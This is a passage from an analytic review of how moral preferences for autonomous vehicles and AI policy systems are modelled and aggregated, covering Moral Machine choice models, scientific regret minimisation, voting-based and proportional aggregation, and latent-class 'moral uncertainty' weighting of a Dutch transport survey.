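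The ranking also depends on the amount of data. With small samples, the choice models did very well and the network did badly. As the sample grew, the choice models stayed at about the same level while the network kept improving and eventually overtook them, at around 100,000 decisions in the earlier version. A laboratory study with 200 people and 24 dilemmas yields 4,800 decisions. At that size, the hybrid would look like the best model, and nobody would have reason to suspect that it was making systematic mistakes.

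With millions of decisions, the usual safeguards against needlessly complicated models work less well. The network has a better AIC than the hybrid model despite having more than three thousand parameters, because the penalty for each parameter is tiny compared with a measure of fit summed over millions of choices.

### Scientific regret minimisation

A researcher who wants to improve a model normally looks at its biggest errors. Agrawal and colleagues argue that this fails in very large datasets, because the biggest errors are mostly noise. If f is the true pattern in people's choices, g is the model, y is the observed data and σ² is the variance of the noise, then

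E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ²

where E means the average over all cases. The researcher wants to find where g departs from f, but only sees where it departs from y. With enough different dilemmas, some will have extreme values of y by accident, and these rise to the top of the list.

The hybrid model's largest error was on a dilemma in which the car is heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. The model predicted that 11.5% of players would choose to kill the people, but according to the data, 99.4% of 649 players did. In each of 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% of players made that choice. The data for this dilemma must be wrong, and changing the model to fit them would have made it worse.

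Their method, scientific regret minimisation, instead compares the model with the neural network. The network has learned from all the similar dilemmas, so it smooths out such accidents, and it predicted 16.8% here. It also makes errors, but with enough data these are smaller than the noise. "Regret" refers to mistakes on cases that the model should have been able to predict. The researcher finds the dilemmas where the model and network disagree most, works out what those dilemmas have in common, adds a feature for it to the model, and repeats the process.

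The largest disagreements at first were in cases like the old woman and the cat. The hybrid's penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally could together outweigh the difference in value between a human and an animal, but most players saved the human. The researchers therefore added a principle that humans come first in any dilemma between humans and animals. The next group of errors concerned young people and old people. The game's designers had built in six contrasts, including these two, and the researchers added all six.

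That raised accuracy from 75.6% to 76.0%. In later rounds they added features for pregnant women and doctors, split the age contrast more finely, and let the contrasts interact with the car's direction and the crossing signal. Interactions are necessary because no single swerving penalty λ can fit the one-against-one dilemmas. To reproduce the figures, the logit rule needs a λ of about 0.7 for a woman against a man, but only about 0.13 for a man against a dog.

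After four rounds, the choice model matched the network's accuracy of 76.8% and its AIC of 0.999, and nearly matched its AUC (0.830 against 0.833). The automatic search through interactions, which supplied the coefficients for the old woman and the cat, did worse on AUC and AIC than even the first round. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the final model is accurate and interpretable. All its features are named, but it has about 200 coefficients, many of which overlap, so it is harder to tell what the players cared about than with the original 22. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) has since automated much of the procedure.

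### Three patterns tested in new experiments

Searching a large dataset for patterns will turn up some accidental ones. Agrawal and colleagues therefore picked three patterns their method had found, registered their predictions in advance and tested them on about 2,000 paid participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

The first pattern is that players don't give criminals the priority over animals that they give other humans. The new participants chose between saving a dog and saving a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. Depending on the crossing signal and the car's direction, they saved the criminal 9 to 24 percentage points less often than the other humans, and all eighteen comparisons were statistically significant. The authors call this criminal dehumanisation. Their model already had a separate coefficient for criminals, so a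 low value for criminals as individuals was not enough to explain the choices. The model also had to exclude criminals from the principle that favours humans.

The second concerns the age of responsibility. One dilemma sets a child against an old person, and another adds the same kind of adult to both sides. In a model that sums values, the two adults cancel out, so the answers should be the same. Moral Machine players did treat the two dilemmas alike when the child was crossing legally. But when the car was heading for a boy who was crossing illegally, 64% saved him if he was alone and only 52% if an adult was with him. The proposed explanation is that players excuse children who break the law, because children are too young to know better, but don't excuse the adult.

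The authors say that the new experiment confirms this, since three of the four differences they predicted were significant. But in the supplementary table, as printed, the differences run the other way. There, 71% saved the boy when an adult was with him and 64% when he was alone. Either the table's two columns are swapped or the effect reversed, so the second pattern is the least secure of the three.

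The third, asymmetric responsibility, arises when there is no crossing signal to show who is crossing legally. If the car was heading for someone players tended to favour, such as a woman or an athlete, they saved that person about as often as the average of the legal and illegal cases. They saved a man or a large person less often than that average. In the new experiment, 14% saved a man in the car's path when there was no signal, compared with an average of 25% across the legal and illegal cases. For a woman the figures were 55% and 50%, not a significant difference. All eight predictions held.

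If the authors' explanation is right, participants who already wanted to save someone were more willing to assume that the person was innocent. The λ for illegal crossing would then depend partly on the character's u, but a model that adds a utilitarian part to a deontological part assumes that the two are separate.

### What the labels cover

The utilitarian model adds up values over everyone affected, as classical utilitarianism does. But classical utilitarianism counts everyone's well-being equally, and the model's coefficients differ from one character to another. In the model used for the old woman and the cat, a girl is worth 1.291, a female doctor 0.860, a man 0.692, a large man 0.428, a homeless person 0.404, an old man 0.263 and a dog 0.152. Criminals and cats dropped out of the list of individual coefficients.

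A utilitarian could defend some of these differences. A girl probably has more years to live than an old man, and a doctor may go on to save other people. A utilitarian would find it much harder to justify valuing an executive at 0.691 and a homeless person at 0.404, or a woman a quarter more than a man. The model cannot separate a judgment about future benefits from a prejudice, because both just raise or lower u.

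The earlier version includes a model closer to classical utilitarianism. It gives all humans one value and all animals another, higher or lower, whichever fits the judgments best. Its accuracy was 63.0%, compared with 73.2% for the model with twenty free coefficients. So about 10 of the 23 percentage points by which the "utilitarian" model exceeded chance came from letting some people count for more than others. The comparison isn't quite fair to classical utilitarianism, because the formula in this version records only whether a type of character is present, not how many there are. Still, a model that values everyone equally can do no better than chance when two groups of people are the same size, as they are in many of these dilemmas.

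The equal-value model and the deontological model with its two penalties both have an accuracy of 63.0%, though the deontological figure comes from a somewhat larger set of decisions. The equal-value model has the higher AUC, 0.702 against 0.631. The utilitarian model's clear advantage over the deontological one therefore depends a good deal on coefficients that many utilitarians would reject.

The deontological model also omits much that a deontologist might care about, such as promises, consent, rights, and whether the car uses one person as a means to save another. None of these varies in the game. The penalty for swerving could reflect a principle against doing harm or merely a reluctance to interfere, two explanations that the I parameter of the CNI model was meant to separate. The penalty for illegal crossing could have a utilitarian basis, if punishing jaywalkers makes others more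 careful.

The labels "utilitarian" and "deontological" become still harder to defend as the model grows. Agrawal and colleagues classify all six contrasts as deontological principles, but few considerations are more utilitarian than one of them, the preference for saving more characters over fewer, which has a coefficient of 0.800 in the final model. In the simpler model, a man was worth more than four times as much as a dog. In the final model, a man is worth 0.339 and a dog 0.333, because a separate principle worth 1.034 now favors humans. Players' choices are the same in both cases, and the weight moved from the "utilitarian" part to the "deontological" part because the researchers added a feature.

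### Self-selected players and forced choices

People found the Moral Machine on their own and chose to play it. Most were college-educated men in their twenties or thirties, and only 27% of those who gave their details were women. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American players to match the census on gender, age, income and education. This did not change the direction or order of the preferences, apart from the weak one between passengers and pedestrians. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that policymakers should not treat the results as definitive evidence of what societies want.

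Reweighting can't correct for other ways in which people who enjoy such a game differ from everyone else. The new experiments suggest that these differences could affect the size of a weight. When there was no signal and the car was heading for the criminal, 44% of Moral Machine players saved the criminal and let the dog die, compared with 68% of the Mechanical Turk participants. Both groups favoured other humans over criminals, but a coefficient fitted to one group would mispredict the other's choices.

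The choices were also artificial. Players knew for certain who would die and who was a doctor, which no car could know, and they had to choose one group or the other. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) tested the effect of removing the forced choice. It asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed, with one question for each contrast. Half got two options, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally.

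With two options, the answers closely matched those of the Moral Machine, and 87.7% chose to save women over men. With three, 97.9% chose equal treatment. Participants were randomly assigned to a version, so most of those who chose to save women would presumably have preferred equality if it had been offered. In a third study, 89.9% of participants preferred a car that considers only things like whether it has to swerve and the number of lives at stake over one that also considers age, gender and status. Bigman and Gray suggest imagining a Moral Machine that made players choose between black people and white people. The results might reveal a racial bias, but nobody would conclude from them that the public wants cars to choose by race.

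In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues accept that players could not ask for equality outright. But they point out that a player who thought age should not matter could have ignored it and decided on other grounds. If everyone had done this, age would have had no effect. They also object to the wording of the third option, the one about equality, because it omits the word "kill", which the first two use.

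In their second study, Bigman and Gray reworded the third option so that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Awad and colleagues point out that support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. It still remained very high on several of them, at 92.6% for gender and 84.7% for status. Lawfulness was the only question on which a majority, 53.1%, now favoured one group. The second study also used a different pool of participants, so the wording may not account for the whole drop.

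The point about ignoring age is weaker than it looks. When people could choose to treat the young and the old equally, about 80% did. If 80% of Moral Machine players had ignored age and the rest had always saved the young, the effect of age would have been 0.20, but it was 0.49. People who want cars to ignore age evidently still save the child when they have to pick someone, so the game measures how they break a tie rather than which policy they support.

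The most useful part of the reply is its previously unpublished data. After a session, players could adjust nine sliders to show how much each consideration should matter, with the midpoint standing for equal treatment. Among the 585,531 who moved at least one slider, the preferences for humans, for more lives, for the young and for people crossing legally remained strong. The midpoint was the most common setting for gender, fitness, staying on course and pedestrians over passengers, where preferences had also been weak in the game. The sliders started at an estimate based on the player's own choices, which would have pulled the answers towards those choices. Awad and colleagues partly allow for this by also looking only at players who moved the slider in question, and they find similar results.

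Social status was the one clear exception. Players favoured high-status characters in the game, but the most common slider setting was to treat statuses equally. Awad and colleagues think the choices may reveal an implicit bias that players would be unhappy to see a car act on. The coefficients that give a doctor or an executive a higher value than a homeless person were fitted to those same choices. A machine that used these "utilitarian" values would therefore adopt a preference that many players rejected when they could set it themselves.

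## From individual weights to one group decision in the Moral Machine data

The hybrid model's single set of coefficients can't show whether players broadly agree or have opposing preferences that cancel out, so two research teams started by modeling individual players. This is difficult because a player who completes one session answers only thirteen dilemmas, fewer than the number of features that vary across the dilemmas.

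### Individual weights around a group norm

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, deal with the shortage of answers in two ways. First, they reduce the number of weights by valuing abstract features, such as female, old, doctor or non-human, rather than each of the twenty characters separately. A female doctor counts once as female and once as a doctor. This cuts the total, including facts such as crossing on a red light, from 24 items to 18 features. Because characters share features, an answer about an old man also carries information about old women.

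Each person has a weight vector, a list of coefficients with one per feature. The model uses it to predict that person's choices the same way the hybrid does.

The other remedy is to let people's answers inform the estimates for other members of their group, such as a country. The model assumes that the weight vector of person i comes from a bell-shaped distribution:

wᵢ ~ Normal(w_g, Σ_g)

The centre w_g is the average of the members' weights. Kim and colleagues call it the group norm, though it isn't a rule like the norms in the CNI model. Σ_g describes how much members differ in the weight they give each feature and which weights tend to vary together. A model with layers like these is called hierarchical. The researchers estimate all the layers at once by Bayesian inference, which combines what is already known about a quantity with new data.

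A simplified case with a single weight w, for saving a young person over an old one, shows how the group affects the individual. Suppose the group norm is 1 and the standard deviation around it is also 1. The typical member then saves the young person 73% of the time. A new respondent faces two such dilemmas and saves the old person both times. If those two answers were the only evidence, her best-fitting weight would be minus infinity, because the fit keeps improving as w falls. The hierarchical model also takes into account how unusual each weight would be in her group. Her most probable weight is the one that maximises

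2 × ln(1 − P) − (w − 1)²/2

where ln is the natural logarithm and P is the probability, under the logit rule, that she saves the young person. The first term measures the fit to her answers, and the second is a penalty for being far from the norm. The maximum is at w = 0, so the model predicts that she will save the young person half the time, though she has never yet done so. After eight answers for the old person, the estimate would be about −1.06 and the prediction 26%. In a more uniform group, with a standard deviation of 0.5, her first two answers would lower the estimate only to 0.67, and the model would still expect her to save the young person 66% of the time.

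The model allows related weights to be correlated. Suppose the weights on infants and on pregnant women have the same spread and a correlation of 0.8. If someone's weight on infants is 1 below the norm, the model estimates that her weight on pregnant women is 0.8 below the norm, even if she has never faced a dilemma with a pregnant woman. Kim and colleagues fitted the model to 1,287 answers from 99 Danish players and found clear differences between individuals around the Danish norm.

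They tested it on 10,000 randomly chosen players, from whom they drew samples of 4 to 128. They fitted each model to a player's first eight answers and predicted the other five. There were three benchmarks:

- one set of weights for everyone, on the original characters;
- one set of weights for everyone, on the abstract features;
- separate weights for each player, with no group.

The hierarchical model and the two benchmarks with common weights became more accurate as the sample grew, but the separate models did not, since other people's answers have no effect on them. Kim and colleagues credit the hierarchical model's lead over common weights to individual differences, and its lead over separate weights to the group layer. They give the accuracies only as curves on a graph, so the size of these gains is hard to judge. They also treated each random sample as one group, so the test supports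 pooling people's answers but can't show that countries or cultures are the right groups to pool.

Response times offer some further support. Among 1,727 American players, answers tended to be slower when the model's predicted probability was closer to one half, as expected if those dilemmas were harder for the player. But crowded scenes also take longer to read, and the choices in them may be harder to predict for other reasons.

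Using the group's answers to help estimate one person's weights is sensible for prediction, but if that person gave few answers, her fitted weights partly reflect other people's judgments. A dissenter will therefore look more like her compatriots than she is. Kim and colleagues leave open how to turn individual weights and group norms into a decision, and refer readers to another team's method.

### One summary model for 1.3 million voters

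That method comes from Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They wanted a system that could make choices, so they treated the players as voters. Their data were 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each.

After collecting the data, they fit a weight vector βᵢ to each voter by maximum likelihood. It has 23 weights, for the counts of the twenty characters, their total number, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. The choice model is a close relative of the logit model that uses normally distributed noise. They then average the vectors of all N voters:

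β̄ = (1/N) × Σᵢ βᵢ

This average defines a single summary model. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, among models of this type, it comes closest to the voters' mean valuation of every outcome. They need a summary because a car can't evaluate 1.3 million models in the fraction of a second it has to decide.

When a dilemma arises, the system applies a voting rule to the preferences that the summary model implies. The choice of rule does not matter here, although voting rules often pick different winners in other settings. Plurality, for example, counts only first places, while the Borda count gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. The choice does not matter because of a property called swap-dominance. Option a swap-dominates option b if every ranking with a above b is at least as common as the same ranking with a and b exchanged. In the summary model, an option with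 a higher average score swap-dominates every option with a lower one. As a result, the highest-scoring option is among the winners under any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never makes an option lose because it moved up in someone's ranking. The car only has to multiply each option's features by the 23 average weights, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total.

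The votes in this elegant theorem are imaginary ones, made by adding random noise to one average weight vector, rather than the votes of the 1.3 million players. Averaging removes most of the disagreement between players before the vote, and no voting rule can recover it.

To check how much the averaging loses, the researchers compared the summary model's choices in 3,000 test cases with the winners of a Borda count among voter models drawn at random. The two matched in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten. With two options, a Borda count is a majority vote, so the summary model nearly always chose the option that most of the voter models preferred. These percentages don't measure how well the system predicts anyone's answers.

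The individual models are probably much less reliable. Each has 23 weights fitted to only 14 answers, so quite different weight vectors can fit the same voter's answers perfectly. In a simulation with 20 artificial voters whose true weights were known, models fitted to 30 comparisons per voter picked the right collective winner in 84.3% of cases, and models fitted to 100 did so in 92.4%. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out when the models are averaged, and suggest Kim and colleagues' method to address the rest. Some of Noothigattu's team also worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. Many voters there answered as many as 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted about 90% of comparisons correctly.

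### An average that none of the voters holds

Even if every individual model were perfect, it would be unclear what their average represents. For example, three voters might care about how many people are saved and whether those people are crossing legally. The car can save three people who are crossing illegally or one person who is crossing legally. Each voter's score for saving the three, relative to saving the one, is twice the voter's weight per life minus the voter's penalty for crossing illegally.

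| | Weight per life | Penalty for illegal crossing | Lives that offset the penalty | Score for saving the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Ben | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Carl | 0.3 | 3.0 | 10 | −2.4 |
| Average | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3 | −0.4 |

Under the voters' average, it takes three extra lives to offset an illegal crossing, though no individual voter thinks so. The car therefore saves the one person, even though Ada and Ben would both save the three.

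Carl's preference prevails because his weights are larger. He may care more than the others, or he may just answer more consistently, since the size of a fitted weight reflects both. Rescaling every voter's vector to the same length before averaging leaves each voter's preferred choice unchanged but changes the group's. Only about 1.2 lives are then needed to offset an illegal crossing, so the car saves the three.

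### How averaging treats minorities

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) study the opposite problem, a majority that wins too often, in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*. Their population has two groups, and the minority makes up a share α of less than one half. All members of a group have the same weight vector, every vector has length 1, and people report their vectors directly. The difference between two options is equally likely to point in any direction. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton acknowledge that these assumptions are artificial, but they make the effect of averaging easy to calculate.

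If weight vectors are arrows, the fraction of choices on which two groups disagree is the angle between their arrows divided by 180°. The average is an arrow somewhere between the two, and the minority wins this share of the disputes:

angle between average and majority / angle between minority and majority

For a minority of 30%, the formula gives these results:

| Angle between the groups | Choices in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
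|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |
| 170° | 94% | 4.3% |

The minority always wins less than its share, and it does worst when it disagrees most with the majority. When the two groups' weight vectors point in nearly opposite directions, adding the minority's vector mostly shortens the majority's instead of turning it, and only the direction of the average affects choices.

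Feffer and colleagues then allow the groups to misreport their preferences. A minority with a 30% share can exaggerate to pull the average its way, but by at most about 25° from whatever the majority reports. The majority can always cancel this by exaggerating in the other direction, so that the average matches its true preferences exactly. If the groups' true preference vectors are less than about 155° apart, there is an equilibrium, a pair of reports that neither group could improve on by changing its own, and in it the majority wins every dispute. At larger angles there is no such equilibrium.

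The result for honest voters seems more worrying than the one for strategic voters, because it does not depend on anyone misreporting their views. To misreport effectively, people would have to know the size of the groups and the direction of the average, and work out which answers to give. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that they would not have to coordinate, but a single voter among a million has almost no influence and so little reason to misreport. Moral Machine players had even less reason, since they were not setting the rules for real cars. An organised campaign could be a real problem for a system whose voters knew that it would use their answers.

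The alternatives that Feffer and colleagues consider also have faults. Taking the median of each weight separately removes the incentive to lie in their model, but the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Using the weights of one person picked at random also removes the incentive, and it gives the minority its proportional share on average. But everyone else's weights then have no effect, which is hard to accept for decisions about life and death.

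### The case for a compromise, and two changes to the rule

Noothigattu and colleagues defend aggregation by arguing that ethicists have debated moral principles for centuries without settling them, while a machine may have to act now. Their system is meant as a last resort, for when technical ways of avoiding the dilemma have failed and the law doesn't determine the answer. Designers could add firm principles over time and use the public's choice wherever those principles don't give an answer. They also cite Vincent Conitzer and colleagues' argument that aggregation may produce better moral judgments than any individual's, because people's idiosyncratic mistakes cancel out.

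The argument about mistakes applies only to errors that people don't share. If most players favour executives over homeless people because of a common bias, averaging will preserve that bias. The argument from necessity is stronger, but it supports compromise in general, and averaging weights is only one form of compromise.

In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) fit one model to each of 197 countries, instead of using a single weight vector. The models then vote on a series of decisions, under rules that take earlier results into account. One rule, proportional approval voting, selects the series with the highest total score. Each voter adds 1 to the score for the first decision they approve of, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on, so voters count for less the more often they have already had their way. This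 rule requires knowing all the decisions in advance, which a car can't, but another of their rules decides one case at a time. The aim is that if 20% of voters agree in every round, about 20% of the decisions go their way.

In a 100-round test, the proportional rules spread satisfaction more equally across countries than a combined model trained on equal numbers of answers from each country. The combined model made the same choice as a simple count of approvals in 84% of rounds, so training on balanced data had not produced a proportional compromise. However, the proportional rules could decide two identical accidents differently because different countries had won the previous rounds, which would be difficult to explain to a victim's family.

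Chandak and colleagues suggest that such rules could also handle moral uncertainty. They mention Nick Bostrom's idea of an imaginary parliament in which each moral theory is represented in proportion to one's credence in it. The voters would then be theories instead of countries, and their shares would be credences.

Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, keep one fixed weight vector but compute it differently. They use the angular mean, which is the vector with the smallest weighted sum of squared angles to the voters' vectors. With two groups, a 30% minority rotates the result 30% of the way from the majority's vector toward its own, so the result sides with the minority in 30% of the groups' disputes, provided the angle between their vectors is below 180°. For any number of voter types, they prove under the same symmetry assumption that a type with share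 α will agree with the resulting rankings on at least a fraction α of all comparisons in the long run.

On Moral Machine data, using the angular mean instead of the ordinary mean makes almost no difference. The weight vectors of the 137 voters in Baharav and colleagues' dataset were 21° apart on average, and the two means differed by 0.03°. Even the voter who agreed least with the means agreed with either on about 81% of comparisons. The means differed noticeably only when Baharav and colleagues kept just the two features on which voters differed most. Chandak and colleagues also had to pick options that divide countries, because randomly generated ones usually produced very similar preferences. Averaging therefore summarizes these players' preferences reasonably well across typical dilemmas, but poorly for dilemmas that really divide them.

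In the two-feature version, the angular mean met the guarantee and the ordinary mean did not, but the guarantee is weak. With 137 voters counted separately, it requires only that each voter agree with the group decision in 1/137 of the comparisons, or 0.7%. The worst-off voter agreed with about 1.4% of the decisions under the angular mean, 0.3% under the ordinary mean, and about 22% under a voting rule that adjusts to each batch of options. The guarantee also does not depend on how many other voters have similar but not identical weights, whereas the guarantees that Chandak and colleagues use grow with the size of any group whose members approve of the same options.

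## Population shares used as credences in a transport policy study

Martinho and colleagues sort people into a few groups, each with its own coefficients, and have an AI system weight the groups by size. They aim to avoid both the slowness of a separate model for each person and the loss of minority views in a single average like that of Noothigattu and colleagues.

They keep the formula for expected choiceworthiness but reinterpret both of its ingredients, Wₜ(a) and C(t). The choiceworthiness of an action under a theory becomes its utility to the members of a class, a change they call a matter of semantics. The credence of a theory becomes "the share of the population that adheres to that theory". They regard this as equivalent to the probability that a randomly sampled person adheres to it. The formula is now

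V(a) = Σₜ P(t) × Vₜ(a)

They support the substitution by noting that population shares, like credences, sum to 1. But any complete set of shares sums to 1, including the shares of Dutch cars of each colour, so this property doesn't justify using population shares as credences.

### The survey and the model

The data came from an earlier survey, reported in *Taboo trade-off aversion* (Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues, 2018), of 99 Dutch people who commuted by car at least three times a week. The survey was about a large national investment in transport. Each proposed policy would either raise or lower each of vehicle tax by €300 a year, travel time by 20 minutes per working day, serious traffic injuries by 100 a year, and traffic deaths by 5 a year. Every respondent supported or opposed each of the 16 possible policies, which gave 1,584 answers.

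The latent class model explains these answers in four steps.

1. Each change is coded as −1 for a decrease and +1 for an increase. Class t values a policy at Σₘ βₘₜ × xₘ, where xₘ is the change in item m and βₘₜ is the class's coefficient for it. Keeping things as they are has its own value, cₜ, which captures any general reluctance to change.
2. The logit rule turns these values into a probability of support. If the policy is worth V to the class, the probability is exp(V) / (exp(V) + exp(cₜ)).
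3. A respondent belongs to the same class for all 16 answers. The model multiplies the probabilities of those answers within each class, multiplies the result by the class's share, and adds up the classes. This gives the probability of the respondent's whole set of answers.
4. Maximum likelihood finds the shares and coefficients that make all 99 sets of answers most probable.

The researchers have to choose the number of classes, but they don't decide in advance who belongs to each class or what its members will care about.

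### Three classes of commuters

Martinho and colleagues fitted models with one to four classes. In the table, a log-likelihood closer to zero means a better fit. Like the AIC, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) penalises extra coefficients, and lower values are better.

| Classes | Log-likelihood | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −721.2 | 1,479.3 |
| 2 | −659.6 | 1,400.3 |
| 3 | −622.1 | 1,369.5 |
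| 4 | −595.8 | 1,361.0 |

The BIC was still falling at four classes, so it favoured four or more. Martinho and colleagues kept three because they thought four or more would be too many to interpret meaningfully, and because a fourth class improved the log-likelihood by less than 4% of the one-class value. This compromise is common when the aim is to describe a population, but it is harder to defend when the classes stand for moral theories, because the machine's credences then depend on how many classes its designers find easy to interpret. The article later recommends statistical criteria like the BIC for choosing how much moral uncertainty to build into an AI system.

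These are the estimates for the three classes. An asterisk marks a coefficient that is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| | Financially driven | Want-it-all | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Vehicle tax | −2.56 | −0.967 | −1.02 |
| Travel time | −0.119* | −0.328 | −1.72 |
| Serious injuries | −0.209* | −1.92 | −0.745 |
| Deaths | −0.561* | −1.41 | −0.36* |
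| Keeping the status quo | −0.519* | 1.52 | 1.24 |

The want-it-all class wants improvements in everything, especially safety, and is reluctant to accept change without them. The efficient class cares most about travel time. The financially driven class prefers any policy that lowers the tax to any policy that raises it, even if the first makes everything else worse and the second makes everything else better.

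Suppose someone supports policy 3, which lowers tax and travel time but increases injuries and deaths, and opposes policy 16, which raises tax and travel time, reduces injuries and increases deaths. From the published estimates, the probability of these two answers is about 85% in the financially driven class, 3% in the want-it-all class and 58% in the efficient class. Combining these probabilities with the classes' population shares gives the person a 45% chance of being in the financially driven class, 6% in the want-it-all class and 48% in the efficient class. The person's other 14 answers would narrow this further.

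The shares are rough because the study had only 99 respondents, and the smallest class amounts to about 14 of them. The model derives the shares from two estimated parameters. If the parameter for the want-it-all class varies across its 95% confidence interval while the other is held fixed, that class's share ranges from about 0.49 to 0.78.

### Two AI systems that nearly always agree

Martinho and colleagues imagine two AI systems that choose policies on behalf of society. The "morally certain" system uses the one-class model, and the "morally uncertain" system uses the weighted sum of the three classes. The two systems ranked the 16 policies identically. The researchers also generated 5,000 random pairs of policies, with changes of any size up to the original amounts. The systems disagreed about 85 of these pairs, or 1.7%. In the three disagreements that the article describes in detail,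 the one-class system chose the faster policy, and the three-class system chose one that was slower or more expensive but safer in some respect.

The classes themselves disagree far more often. Of the 120 possible pairs among the 16 policies, any two classes rank between 28 and 33 in opposite orders. The disagreement disappears because of the weighted sum. Each class's value is a sum of coefficients times changes, so the weighted sum of the classes has the same form:

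Σₜ P(t) × Σₘ βₘₜ × xₘ = Σₘ (Σₜ P(t) × βₘₜ) × xₘ

The expression in brackets is just the average coefficient for item m. The three-class system therefore behaves exactly like a system with a single set of coefficients, which can be calculated from the published figures:

| | One-class model | Average of the three classes |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle tax | −0.98 | −1.20 |
| Travel time | −0.52 | −0.60 |
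| Serious injuries | −1.11 | −1.43 |
| Deaths | −0.79 | −1.07 |

The angle between these two vectors is only about 2.5°. Feffer and colleagues divided the angle by 180° to estimate the share of choices on which two vectors differ. That rule gives about 1.4% here, close to the 1.7% in the simulation.

Martinho and colleagues average weight vectors in their final step, as Noothigattu and colleagues did, although they present their own approach as one that doesn't require averaging. Knowing the classes is still useful, since a designer could let them vote or take turns, but the weighted sum doesn't use them in either way.

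This also weakens one of the article's arguments for preferring the three-class system, that several classes explain the observed choices better than one. The model that fits better keeps the classes separate and mixes their choice probabilities. The AI system mixes their utilities instead, which leaves it with a single set of coefficients. The one-class model, estimated by maximum likelihood, already uses the single set that fits the answers best, so the AI system cannot fit them better.

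### A 65% class that loses

Using shares as credences doesn't guarantee that the largest class's preferred policy is chosen. Martinho and colleagues do not discuss the choice between policies 3 and 16, but the article and its supplement give the coefficients and utilities needed to work it out. The arithmetic below uses the unrounded shares.

| Class | Share | Utility of policy 3 | Utility of policy 16 | Difference | Share × difference |
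|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financially driven | 0.138 | 1.390 | −3.550 | 4.940 | 0.684 |
| Want-it-all | 0.646 | −0.515 | 0.735 | −1.250 | −0.808 |
| Efficient | 0.215 | 2.875 | −1.115 | 3.990 | 0.860 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.479 | −0.257 | | 0.736 |

Both policies increase deaths by the same amount, so choosing between them means weighing lower tax and shorter journeys against fewer injuries. The want-it-all class prefers policy 16, but policy 3 has the higher weighted sum. With these utilities, the want-it-all class would need a share of about 0.78 for policy 16 to have the higher sum.

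This could be the right result. The formula is meant to let a strong preference outweigh a weak one, and the two smaller classes have preferences three to four times as strong as the want-it-all class's. But the logit rule predicts that a direct vote among the three classes would be nearly tied, with about 51% for policy 16. So policy 3's comfortable lead in the weighted sum depends on the size of the utility differences, and therefore on whether the classes' utilities are in the same unit.

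Respondents compared each policy with the status quo, never with another policy, and Chorus and colleagues report that only 29% supported policy 3 and 7% supported policy 16. The published utility tables add the value of keeping the status quo to each policy, although in the survey it belonged to opposing the policy. This constant cancels when two policies are compared, but its inclusion means that a positive number in the tables does not mean that a policy is better than doing nothing. If the constant were correctly assigned to opposing the policy, an AI system that could also do nothing would reject policies 3 and 16 and accept only 5 of the 16 policies.

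### Steadier answers or stronger concern

Scale is the overall size of a class's coefficients. Like the size of an individual voter's weights, it reflects both how much people care and how consistently they answer. The two are mixed because the logit rule fixes the variance of the noise at π²/6, or about 1.64, in every class. If two classes care equally about injuries but the noise in one class's answers has half the standard deviation, that class's coefficients will be twice as large.

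The one-class model, fitted to the same 99 people, shows this effect. Its coefficients are 13% to 26% smaller than the averages of the three classes because it treats disagreement between commuters as noise, which shrinks its estimates. A class that still contains people with different priorities will have its coefficients shrunk in the same way. The BIC improves when a fourth class is added, which suggests that at least one of the three classes is mixed like this.

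Suppose members of the two smaller classes answered half as noisily as the want-it-alls. Halving the smaller classes' utilities would then put all three classes on the same scale. The difference between the policies becomes 0.342 + 0.430 − 0.808 = −0.036, so the machine now chooses policy 16. The margin is tiny, but the 99 people would have given the same answers, and the model would have fitted them equally well.

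Asking more questions of the same kind would not solve the problem, because people's choices reveal only the ratio of concern to noise. Chorus and colleagues checked whether answers were noisier for certain kinds of policy, such as those that traded safety for money or time, and found no difference. But that test compared policies, so it doesn't show whether some groups of people gave noisier answers than others.

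There are several ways to give the classes a common unit, and they don't all favour the same policy:

| Treatment of the utilities | Policy 3 minus policy 16 | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.74 | Policy 3 |
| Halved for the two smaller classes | −0.04 | Policy 16 |
| Divided by each class's standard deviation over all 16 policies | 0.35 | Policy 3 |
| Divided by each class's standard deviation over these two policies | −0.58 | Policy 16 |
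| Converted into euros of annual vehicle tax | €83 | Policy 3 |

Dividing by the standard deviation is the normalisation from Bogosian's procedure. Normalising over all 16 policies doesn't reverse the choice, because the standard deviations are fairly similar (2.63, 2.59 and 2.16). The want-it-all class has strong preferences overall, but its strong feelings about deaths don't affect this comparison. If we normalise over the two policies alone, the 65% class determines the choice, as the theory with the higher credence did in the trolley case.

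These conversions remove the scale problem, since multiplying a class's coefficients by any positive number no longer affects the result. But each requires an assumption that can't be tested with the survey. Normalizing by the standard deviation assumes that every class has the same amount at stake across the chosen policies. Converting into euros assumes that €1 of tax matters equally to everyone, which seems doubtful for a class defined by its sensitivity to tax.

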